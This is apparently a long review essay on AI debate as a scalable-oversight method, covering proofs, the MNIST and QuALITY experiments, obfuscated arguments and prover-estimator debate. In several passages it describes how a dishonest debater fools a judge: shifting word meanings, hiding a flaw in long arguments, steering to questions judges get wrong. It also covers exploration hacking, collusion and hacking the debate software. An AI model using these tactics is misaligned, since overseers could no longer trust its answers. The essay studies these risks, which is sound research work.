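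The mathematical idea of all-powerful speakers convincing a limited judge goes back to work on theoretical computing machines in 1981, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Irving and colleagues later proposed using it to train AI.

"Optimal" play means that each speaker always makes the best move available, assuming the opponent will do the same. The speakers may need unlimited computing power to find these moves, and the result also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues therefore describe the result as an analogy, and they don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) doubt that the result describes how AI systems will surpass people. They expect AI systems to do so mainly by learning facts about the world that people have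 not learned, rather than by solving the hardest problems in NP.

In theory, one speaker is enough for purely mathematical problems. A polynomial-time judge can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE by asking a single untrusted speaker random questions. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that this theorem fails when the calculation must consult a black box, which gives answers without revealing how it reaches them. Human judgement is a black box because nobody can write it out as a program. The same paper shows that the judge can still verify answers efficiently if two speakers compete. However, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops one-speaker methods for this situation, so competition may not always be necessary.

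### An early test with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image, and one defended the right digit while the other defended a wrong one. The judge, a small image-recognition network, saw only the pixels the players revealed. The players took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had seen four or six. They could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them, and every pixel had to be part of the writing.

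The experimenters did not train the players. Before each move, a player searched through 10,000 continuations and used the judge network to see how they would turn out. In one version of the game, the liar had to name its digit at the start, and the judge chose between the two digits the players had named. In the other, the judge could choose any of the ten digits, and the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit. The table shows how often the judge chose the right digit.

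| Pixels revealed | Pixels chosen at random, no debate | Debate, liar not committed to a digit | Debate, liar committed to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column makes debate look better than it was, because a judge who guesses between two digits will be right half the time, but one who guesses among ten will be right only a tenth of the time. (The liar also had an advantage, because the experimenters tried all nine possible lies for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked.) When the judge chose from ten digits both with and without a debate, debate improved its accuracy by 11.5 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six.

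The successful lies were mostly about eights and nines, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. An honest player could have shown that a 5 was not an 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules did not allow players to reveal blank spots. Refuting a lie is easier than telling one only if the honest speaker is allowed to show the judge the relevant evidence.

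Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. Each debater could describe the photograph freely but reveal only one pixel. If Alice falsely said that a pixel was green, Bob could reveal it and win, so by leaving a pixel hidden he was in effect admitting that her claim about it was true. The researchers found lying extremely difficult, but they played only informally.

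In both games the judge lacked only information, so neither shows how debate would work for a judge who could not understand the evidence.

### How much of the debate does the judge have to read?

A debate about a long calculation may itself be very long, and human judges have limited time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how little a judge can read and still decide correctly. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) that the judge must inspect for the honest speaker to be able to win against any opponent. The count includes bits the judge reads from the original question as well as from the transcript.

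In the ledger debate, their method would have Alice write down the running total after each of the 1,024 payments and Bob name one line that he claims is wrong. The judge reads the line number, the previous running total, the payment and the new running total, then does one addition. If Alice's final total is false, at least one line must contain a mistake, and Bob can name it. If she has made no mistakes, any line he names will be correct.

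Bob can name any of the 1,024 lines with ten bits, because ten binary digits have 1,024 possible combinations. To count the other bits exactly, Brown-Cohen and colleagues break the calculation into gates, tiny operations that each combine two bits into one. For a calculation with s gates, the judge has to read at most

log₂ s + 3

bits. The logarithm is the length of Bob's message, which says where the mistake is, and the other three bits are the two inputs and the output of the gate he names. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one bit.

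The same method also works on the judge's own reasoning. Alice writes out every step by which the judge would have reached a verdict, Bob points to a faulty one, and the judge checks only that step. For any problem that an efficient debate can decide, the judge therefore needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. The exact result is for PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class than PSPACE, in which the judge also gets some advance help that depends only on the question's length. No method can do much better, because if every bit of an n-bit question affects the answer, the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits.

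For a question a million bits long, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of bits the judge must read at around 20. That is roughly the base-2 logarithm of a million, and about the minimum possible when the answer depends on every bit. The upper limit also depends on how complicated the judge's own checking would be. If that checking would take a trillion logic gates, the formula gives only about 43 bits.

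The debaters' work does not shrink in the same way. Alice would have to write down a trillion values and Bob would have to find the wrong one. In the proof, both have unlimited computing power.

### What has to be true for this to work

A debate has to end at something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues observe that two speakers can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody shows the coin. They are more hopeful about steps that the judge only partly understands. If both speakers agree that left adjoints are unique and that a certain functor is a left adjoint, the judge can see that the functor is unique without knowing what the terms mean.

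But the judge can safely follow such a step only if the words keep their meaning. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worry that a speaker might define a term differently in different parts of an argument. A judge who sees only the last step might not notice. (Euthydemus confused Cleinias in much this way.) Buhl and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, also suspect that some truths can't be broken into steps. For example, an experienced researcher may be right about which experiment is worth doing but unable to prove it.

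The judge's mistakes must not follow a pattern that a speaker can exploit. Suppose that ten of the 1,024 payments are illegible, and the judge accepts whatever Alice says about them. If the debate ended at a random payment, this would matter only about 1% of the time. But Alice can put her whole error into an illegible payment and win every time. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes the general problem. People may seldom be wrong about ordinary questions, but debaters may steer towards an unusual set of questions that people often get wrong.

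UK AISI suggests letting Bob overrule the judge on a small fraction of questions. Alice would then win only if her argument still worked when the judge was wrong that often. But someone has to decide which set of questions the fraction refers to. Ten payments are 1% of this ledger, but they could be all of the payments on which debates end.

Random mistakes by the judge look less dangerous, and Buhl and colleagues expect them to cancel out over the course of training. Lechner and colleagues use an artificial problem to show that such mistakes don't always cancel out. If the judge is always right, the debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they train. If a random selection of verdicts is wrong, the debaters can make at least three mistakes on average for every two wrong verdicts, whatever strategy they use.

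The speakers also need to be about equally skilled. Irving and colleagues accept that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he can't refute. Self-play helps because the same model argues both sides. *How to Avoid Debate* objects that it may be unrealistic to assume that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. The 2018 rules rely on the reward to produce a truthful speaker rather than assigning one.

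Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras found a way to debate some problems that doesn't require the speakers to be equally skilled. If a computer can solve a problem in T steps, the honest speaker needs only about T × log T steps to argue for the answer, and has a clear advantage even over a liar with unlimited computing power. For harder problems, a debate may not favour the true answer even when the speakers are equally skilled, because an argument may contain a flaw that neither can find.

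The speakers also must not work together against the judge. When two surgeons competed for the patient's business, both gained by hiding the same trials. In a zero-sum debate, anything Alice gains by deceiving the judge is a loss to Bob, so he does better if he exposes her. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both speakers whenever both were honest, but they had no definition of honesty to build into the reward, and the speakers might have agreed on a consistent set of lies. A zero-sum rule would not help if a system could hack the debate software and record a win for both sides.

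Finally, training has to find the winning strategy, and a proof that the strategy exists does not show that training will find it. Irving and colleagues describe how training could go in circles. Both systems learn to be honest and, with no lies left to expose, forget how to expose them. One then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

Lechner and colleagues found another way for training to fail. In their example, Alice chooses between two answers to the same question and between two supporting arguments, and she keeps any combination until it loses. One combination is the right answer with an argument that nobody can refute, and Bob can defeat the other three. Suppose Bob's training aims only to reduce the number of debates he would lose in the worst case. In that case, Alice starts with the unbeatable combination and he loses every debate whatever he does. All his strategies are therefore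 equally good by this measure, including one that lets Alice win with a wrong answer and an argument he could have refuted. She has a one-in-four chance of starting with that combination, and if she does, she never gives it up.

The remedy is to penalize Bob only for losing debates he could have won. Alice then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before she settles on the right answer. But Lechner and colleagues also describe a problem where this remedy fails. In the worst case, opposed speakers get half the questions wrong, while cooperating speakers get at most one wrong.

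A capable system might also deliberately avoid certain good arguments during training, so that training never rewards them. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to rule it out.

### Truth as a way to win

None of these proofs assumes that a speaker wants the truth. A speaker's reward depends only on the verdict. Buhl and colleagues argue that training could make a system "honest", by which they mean that it gives correct answers. Li and colleagues describe rules, for a restricted class of problems, that make honesty a dominant strategy, meaning a speaker's best choice whatever the opponent does. A speaker who cared only about winning would therefore choose honesty.

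By Plato's definition, both speakers in such a debate are practising eristic. Socrates said he would be glad to lose an argument if he was wrong, but the 2018 game penalizes a speaker who changes its mind. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through the holiday debate, she should lose even if Hawaii is the best choice, because Bob's answer, Bali, was enough to beat Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this would be unnatural in a human discussion, where people learn from each other as they talk. They defend the rule because they are interested in fully trained speakers, who would have given their best answer at the start.

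A speaker who argues only to win will lie whenever lying works better. If a payment in the ledger is illegible, the reward that made Alice honest elsewhere now favours a false total. A speaker who expects to lose may also try a misleading argument, since a bad defeat counts the same as a narrow one. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could give graded scores instead of a simple win or loss, so that a speaker whose misleading argument failed would score lower.

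## What if the honest side cannot find the flaw in a false argument?

In the ledger debate, Bob could reliably beat Alice only because he knew the true subtotals. A false argument must have a flaw, but debate works only if a speaker can find it.

You can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake, just as you can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If n is an odd prime, dividing 2<sup>n−1</sup> by n always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2<sup>14</sup> by 15 leaves 4, so 15 is not prime, and you can work this out without knowing that its factors are 3 and 5. Similar tests quickly show that a number hundreds of digits long is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of such a number on an ordinary computer.

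*Debate update*, a 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano, turns this into a debate about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime, divides its possible factors into two ranges, and says that neither contains a factor. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which. If he could always tell, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor.

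### Debates between people

Barnes and Christiano came to this problem after watching people debate. In 2019 they belonged to a team at OpenAI that used human debaters as stand-ins for AI systems. *Writeup*, the team's first report, describes debates about short, tricky physics problems. One problem is whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. Two people who understood the problem argued before a judge who did not, with one honestly defending the right answer and the other defending a worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

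At first the debaters wrote freely, and the debates did not work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or reply with another question. The team therefore made both debaters break their arguments into short claims and pursue one disputed claim at a time. The judge then decided the whole debate based only on the last claim.

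Dishonest debaters then began to change what they meant by a word during the debate. One of them argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but that water has taken the place of the air, so the tub need not overflow. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but it doesn't displace more. The debater used whichever meaning suited the claim under attack. The honest debater could point this out, but explaining it took more words than the rules allowed, and judges found it hard to follow.

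The team's remedy was cross-examination. When an AI debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the debater at that moment. Its opponent can later ask the copy, which hasn't seen the rest of the debate, a short question. The opponent may ask several times and show the judge any of the answers. In the iceberg debate, the opponent would ask whether "displacement" covers the ice alone or the air as well. If the copy consistently says the ice alone, the opponent attacks the step from displacement to overflow. If it consistently includes the air, the opponent attacks the claim that displacement increases. If its answers conflict, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

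Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team devised substitutes. In one, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers the question. Barnes and colleagues thought that cross-examination helped in practice, though they did not measure how much. In theory, cross-examination extends what an ideal debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially longer than the problem statement.

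Cross-examination works much like the elenchus, because a questioner tests a speaker's answers against each other. It is harder to evade, since Protagoras could remember what he had said and try to see where Socrates was leading him, while a copy of an AI debater doesn't know what its answer will be compared with. But a contradiction still shows only that the answers can't all be true, which is the problem Vlastos found in the elenchus, and a speaker with a consistent false story never contradicts himself. In a debate, once the speaker has committed himself to a single meaning, an opponent who knows which claim is false can also attack it directly, and the judge may be able to check it.

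### An argument with 1,000 steps

Suppose Alice gives an argument of 1,000 steps for a false conclusion. The argument depends on every step, but exactly one is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob must choose one step for the judge to check. He has a one in 1,000 chance of choosing the false one, and Alice wins if he chooses any other. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. The judge can't side with Bob whenever he says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a true argument.

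Checking a few more steps barely helps. Suppose the judge initially thinks a 1,000-step argument is equally likely to have one false step or none. If she checks one random step and finds it true, the probability of a false step falls from 50% to 49.97%. After she has checked 100 steps and found them all true, it is still 47%, and after 900 it is 9%.

Alice can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. She wants to defend a conclusion F that is false. She picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

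1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of the two claims is false, but nobody can say which without knowing whether A is true. If it is, the second claim is false, and if it isn't, only the first is, because logicians count "if A, then F" as true whenever A is false. Alice can then support each claim in the same way, with another uncertain statement, which gives her four claims after two rounds and 1,024 after ten, still with only one false.

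Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so some flaws may have been easier to find than they thought. But honest arguments were long and fragile too. One had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. When the debaters reached claims simple enough to judge, their largest disagreement was over whether something was almost certain or 96% likely. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which is hard for someone who doesn't know physics.

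Bob might try to move the debate from the conclusion to the argument. In the debate about RSA-2048, he could say that his proof is simple enough for Alice to find any mistake in it, while nobody could be expected to find the mistake in hers. Barnes and Christiano think this might persuade the judge in the case of prime numbers. In physics, though, an expert may distrust an argument only because similar approaches have failed before, and such experience is hard to pass on in a debate.

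They conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw in it, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. Doubly-efficient debate relies on the first condition, and the protocols that followed it rely on the second.

### Writing out the whole argument

In the doubly-efficient debate of 2023, Alice writes out every step of her argument and the judge checks only the one that Bob disputes. Each step must be small enough for a person to check, so Alice cannot claim in one step that a huge range of numbers contains no factor of a given number. She would have to write out every division, and there are far too many. If she writes out 1,000 checkable steps, Bob can go through all of them and find the false one.

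The honest side needs only a feasible amount of computation, however powerful its opponent is, and longer arguments do not require more human judgements.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also adapt the method for steps that people may disagree about. In their example, Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out badly designed ones. She says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in one study. If Bob disputes this, the judge puts the question to many people, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

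If Bob doesn't dispute it, the argument continues with "flawed" 75% of the time and with "not flawed" 25% of the time. Neither debater should control this choice, so each asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If the copies answer 0.70 and 0.55, the total is 1.25, which leaves 0.25. This is below 0.75, so they treat the study as flawed. The result is random as long as at least one copy chooses its number at random, independently of the other.

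With these rules, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and the judge can become more certain by repeating the debate and taking the majority result. But this requires that small errors in the probabilities have a limited effect on the final answer. If every probability is off by up to one percentage point, the probability of a given final answer must change by no more than K points. The number of human judgements grows with the square of K. With K equal to 1, the numbers in the published protocol work out to about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. The proof is meant to show that the number of judgements can stay fixed, not that it is practical.

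The other drawback is the amount of writing required. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a programmer, who would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. Barnes and Christiano also believe that experts can often be 90% sure of an answer without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, a case for it that a layperson could check.

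### Making the critic give probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, again lets Alice leave most of her argument unwritten. Alice, the prover, supports her answer with several subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They break that subclaim down in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses if she got it wrong.

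Alice, rather than Bob, now has to find a mistake. Suppose she again presents 1,000 steps, one of them false, and Bob says that her conclusion is false but that each step is 99.9% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent because he believes exactly one step is false but doesn't know which. Alice picks a step at random and says that his probability is too low. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the step is true, and she gains 0.001, the difference between Bob's 0.999 and 1. In the remaining case she has picked the false step and loses 0.999, so on average she gains nothing. She can't do better because she doesn't know where the flaw is.

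(Alice would not really present 1,000 steps at once. Bob has to give a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, and 1,000 subclaims have 2<sup>1,000</sup> combinations. The protocol therefore has her split each claim into only a few subclaims at a time.)

Now suppose that Alice is honest and all 1,000 steps are true. Bob can give the same estimates. Each is wrong by only 0.001, so he can deny a true conclusion with almost no penalty. He cannot tell the two arguments apart any better than the judge could.

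An honest Alice can therefore count on winning only if her argument is stable, which means that small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ (the Greek letter rho). If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

If an argument has 1,000 steps that all have to hold, ρ is 1,000. A 0.1% chance of error in each step is then enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong.

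Alice can sometimes find a more stable argument for the same conclusion, and she needs only one. A programmer, for example, might support her code with many overlapping tests, so that Bob can doubt any one of them without doubting the code. But if Alice can find only unstable arguments, she may lose even though she is right. Bob can still resist unstable arguments that are false, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the protocol needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe.

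Their guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the verdict on any one question may be wrong. Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so they suggest training him several times for each time they train her. That way, she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

It is unclear whether training would find the Bob that the proof requires. The proof constructs him with a procedure that uses the right answers, which nobody would have in practice. It shows that a suitable Bob exists and needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, but not how to find him. The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision contains the repaired proof.

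### How much checking is unavoidable?

In 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a simpler protocol for the same kind of stable argument. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, Bob can show this and she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random and they continue with that one. Bob has to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but not which subclaim is false.

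Suppose Alice says that a statistical method is sound because 60 of the 90 published papers on it are correct and support it. If fewer than half actually do, she is wrong about at least 15 of those 60, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a bad paper when he checks one of them at random. If she had claimed only a bare majority, 50 papers out of 99, a single bad paper could overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

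| Alice's argument | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a false subclaim, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 90 papers support the claim | 4 | 1 in 4 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 50 | 1 in 50 |
| 1,000 steps, all of which have to hold | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If the argument has d levels, Bob catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>. With three levels and a ρ of 4, this is one in 64, so about 190 repetitions would give him a 95% chance of catching it. By comparison, if each claim rested on 90 others, a full check would cover 729,000 subclaims. The guarantee on Bob's chance of catching a false answer holds for every individual question, unlike the prover-estimator guarantee.

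An honest Alice never loses under these rules if the judge makes no mistakes. But if the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, she would have about an 85% chance of rejecting at least one true claim over 190 repetitions. Alice could then lose an honest debate unless the rules allowed for a few such rejections.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better, because any such protocol needs on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup> checks. For 1,000 separate steps that all have to hold, Bob and the judge must check at least 900 between them to be right 95% of the time. Doubly-efficient debate does not escape this limit, because the judge checks only one step but Bob has to check the rest. If Bob is honest but can check only a few of the 1,000 steps, no such protocol can make the verdict reliable.

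The limit applies to one way of breaking down a claim, and Alice may know a more robust one. It also doesn't apply if someone can look inside the black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking debaters for computer-checkable proofs of any mathematical subclaims, since a program can easily check 1,000 steps. They would reserve prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

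The difficulty remains even without an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* describes methods in which a single speaker proves its answer to the judge. According to Li and colleagues, one of these methods works only if a small share of wrong judgements can't change the result, which is again a kind of stability. Another requires the judgements to follow a simple algebraic pattern, which human judgements are unlikely to do.

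### An attempt to train the players

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models to play the prover-estimator game. They used multiple-choice questions about passages, often several thousand words long. The prover broke down the claim that an answer was correct into subclaims, and the estimator, which could also see the passage, gave a probability for each one. Two commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, took the place of the human judge. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a very small model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Guan and Hou later repeated the training with models of three and eight billion parameters.

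The players learned very little. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its errors went up and down without clearly shrinking. In a sample debate, the three-billion-parameter estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, which made them almost uninformative. The prover's subclaims in the same debate had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. In the main experiment, training barely changed the prover's behaviour, and its average reward was mostly negative.

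Guan and Hou write that the players either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Their measurements fit the second description much better, because the prover hardly changed during training and so had not learned to exploit the estimator. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between what the game rewards and what training can learn, and they deny that the models' small size explains it. Yet they also list model size among the likely causes, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The test did not follow the protocol exactly, because they trained the estimator directly on the judge's labels instead of on its rewards in the game.

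The experiment did not test whether prover-estimator debate defeats obfuscated arguments, because Guan and Hou kept the debates short to save computing power and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. They also report no final accuracy on the questions and no results for the ordinary debate they had planned as a comparison. They don't regard their result as a refutation of the protocol. They propose first making sure that the judge's labels are reliable and training the estimator by itself, then testing the players on long arguments with hidden mistakes.

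## Do judges answer more questions correctly after a debate?

Guan and Hou tried to train their players, but most experiments on debate don't train the speakers. Researchers tell people or existing AI models to argue, show the exchange to a judge who doesn't know the answer, and count how often the judge chooses correctly. These experiments can show whether a judge learns anything useful from a debate, but not how the speakers would argue after long training.

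### Questions about a story

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The researchers kept the right answer to each question and one tempting wrong answer. A judge who hasn't read the story can rarely guess the answer from general knowledge, because the events are invented.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for each answer and quote up to three short passages from the story in support. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story for each question. Depending on the question, they saw the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments. They did best with the quotations but no arguments.

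*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added rebuttals, because the two arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other. Sixteen judges answered each question twice, with up to five minutes each time, and could decline to answer. Under the simpler of two payment schemes, they chose correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and the quotations, 72.8% when they also had the arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. These small differences may be due to chance, but they give no sign that debate helped.

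Debate did better when the judge could not open the story. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited most of their debaters from New York University's debating team. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, in which a single adviser defended one answer. When GPT-4 argued in place of people, judges did equally well after a debate and after a consultancy.

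Akbir Khan and colleagues found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that judges answered more questions correctly after a debate between AI models. Each debater was a copy of GPT-4 Turbo that wrote sixteen versions of each argument and submitted the one another model rated most persuasive. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

| Help the judge received | AI judges | Human judges |
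|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the speakers were. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more. Michael and colleagues found a likely reason when they examined judges' mistakes. In 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked a good argument or passage, which a more skilful debater would have found. In 52% of the consultancies that the judge got wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilful consultant would presumably do better.

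This is the best early evidence for Irving and colleagues' claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Developers had already trained these models to be honest, though, and Khan and colleagues noticed that the debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Better instructions and more tempting wrong answers made them concede less often, but a model with more practice at lying might have defended them better.

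### What the quotations do

In the 2022 experiments, judges could look at the story, and the researchers compared debate with a condition in which judges already had the quotations. In later experiments, judges got quotations only from the debaters, so the gains might come mostly from the quotations rather than the arguing.

Khan and colleagues tested this by removing either the arguments or the quotations. AI judges who saw only arguments did worse than judges who saw both, and judges who saw only quotations did best. That agrees with what Parrish and colleagues found, although one experiment looks like a success for debate and the other like a failure. Without genuine quotations, the dishonest speaker could invent a different story in which his answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

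Opposed debaters still help in these experiments, because each has a reason to quote the passages that the other would leave out, as in the models of competing advocates. But the judge lacks only information, which the debaters can supply.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, from Google DeepMind, also tested judges that were less capable than the debaters. It used nine sets of questions. In three, as before, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In the other six, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a weaker model. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

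When the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, every judge except the weakest answered more questions correctly after a debate than alone. When no text was hidden, the benefit nearly disappeared. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after a debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging debates between copies of itself, did worse than when it answered alone. On the questions with a hidden text, judges who were given the text did better than those who heard a debate about it.

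### A weak rival

In the DeepMind experiments, debate beat consultancy on every kind of question. But the experimenters made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. Suppose a surgeon's opinion is right in 84% of cases. A patient who always believes him will also be right in 84% of cases. If he has to toss a coin to decide what to recommend, she will be right only half the time. A second specialist would then look very valuable, mainly because the surgeon's recommendations were random.

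Michael and colleagues chose this design to represent the worst case, since training on human ratings might produce a system that sounds right whether or not it is. The design also meant that the judge in a consultancy started from even odds, as in a debate. But the result is weak evidence about how debate compares with an adviser that gives its own opinion. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, an AI model that could read the story got 92.5% of the answers right, so a judge who accepted such a model's answers would have done far better than the 76% that AI judges reached after debates.

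In open consultancy, the adviser picks the answer it defends. In 2024, Fabien Roger proposed comparing debate with this method. He wanted researchers to train the adviser to convince the judge, which makes open consultancy harder for debate to outperform. Most later experiments have not trained the adviser. The DeepMind team found that the adviser picked the right answer to 84% of the questions that had neither a hidden text nor images. The judge was about as likely to accept the adviser's answer when it was wrong as when it was right.

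The team compared this with "open debate", in which one debater defends the answer it prefers and an opponent defends the other. Judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was no better than in open consultancy, and weaker judges were often less accurate.

The better arrangement depends on how the judge's verdict will be used. A patient making one decision may do best to believe a surgeon who is usually right. But if a developer trains a model on the verdicts of a judge who approves nearly everything, the training rewards mistakes about as much as correct answers. The developer needs a judge who notices when the model is wrong, even if that judge is somewhat less accurate overall.

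People who talk to a single AI adviser have the same difficulty. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people had little confidence in their own answer, models persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. People who were already confident of the truth were harder to mislead, but they also have the least need for an adviser.

### When people expect the adviser to be right

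Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) reported a more encouraging result in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant answered more questions correctly than either they or the assistant did alone. This suggested that an ordinary conversation might be enough for people to find an assistant's mistakes.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found a less impressive explanation for part of the result. On questions of factual knowledge, people were less likely to be right if they exchanged more than one message with the assistant. They may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest. This strategy does better than either the person or the assistant alone when each knows things the other doesn't, but it has no advantage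 over the assistant alone once the assistant knows everything the person knows.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 people. Participants answered four difficult two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could question an AI model, which they knew was usually but not always right. Its first answer was right for three of the four questions. Before the conversation, half the participants also read arguments the model had written for both answers, which amounts to a single-round debate.

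The participants got 71% of the answers right after talking to the model, but would have got 75% by always accepting its first answer. Those who had read both arguments got 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved. The arguments did help when the model was wrong, which is also when open debate helped the DeepMind team's AI judges. Recchia and colleagues had not planned their comparison of these cases in advance, so it is weaker evidence than their overall result.

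Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model's first answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had simply changed its answer. In 40, the person had caught the model contradicting itself or had pieced together the answer by questioning it from several directions. The researchers warn that this kind of questioning, which is something like the elenchus, would not work on a model whose false beliefs were consistent or on one that was good at lying.

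A second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone first saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and half also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. The group with the list got 73% right and the group without it 74%. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong.

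People who already believe something tend to notice the evidence that supports it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. An opponent could counteract this bias by pointing out evidence on the other side. But in practice judges will often already know which answer the capable system prefers, and they may then discount what the opponent says.

### A critic who is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal removed both the hidden text and the forced lying. A proposer solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic, which is another copy of the same model, can agree or disagree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The paper compares this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

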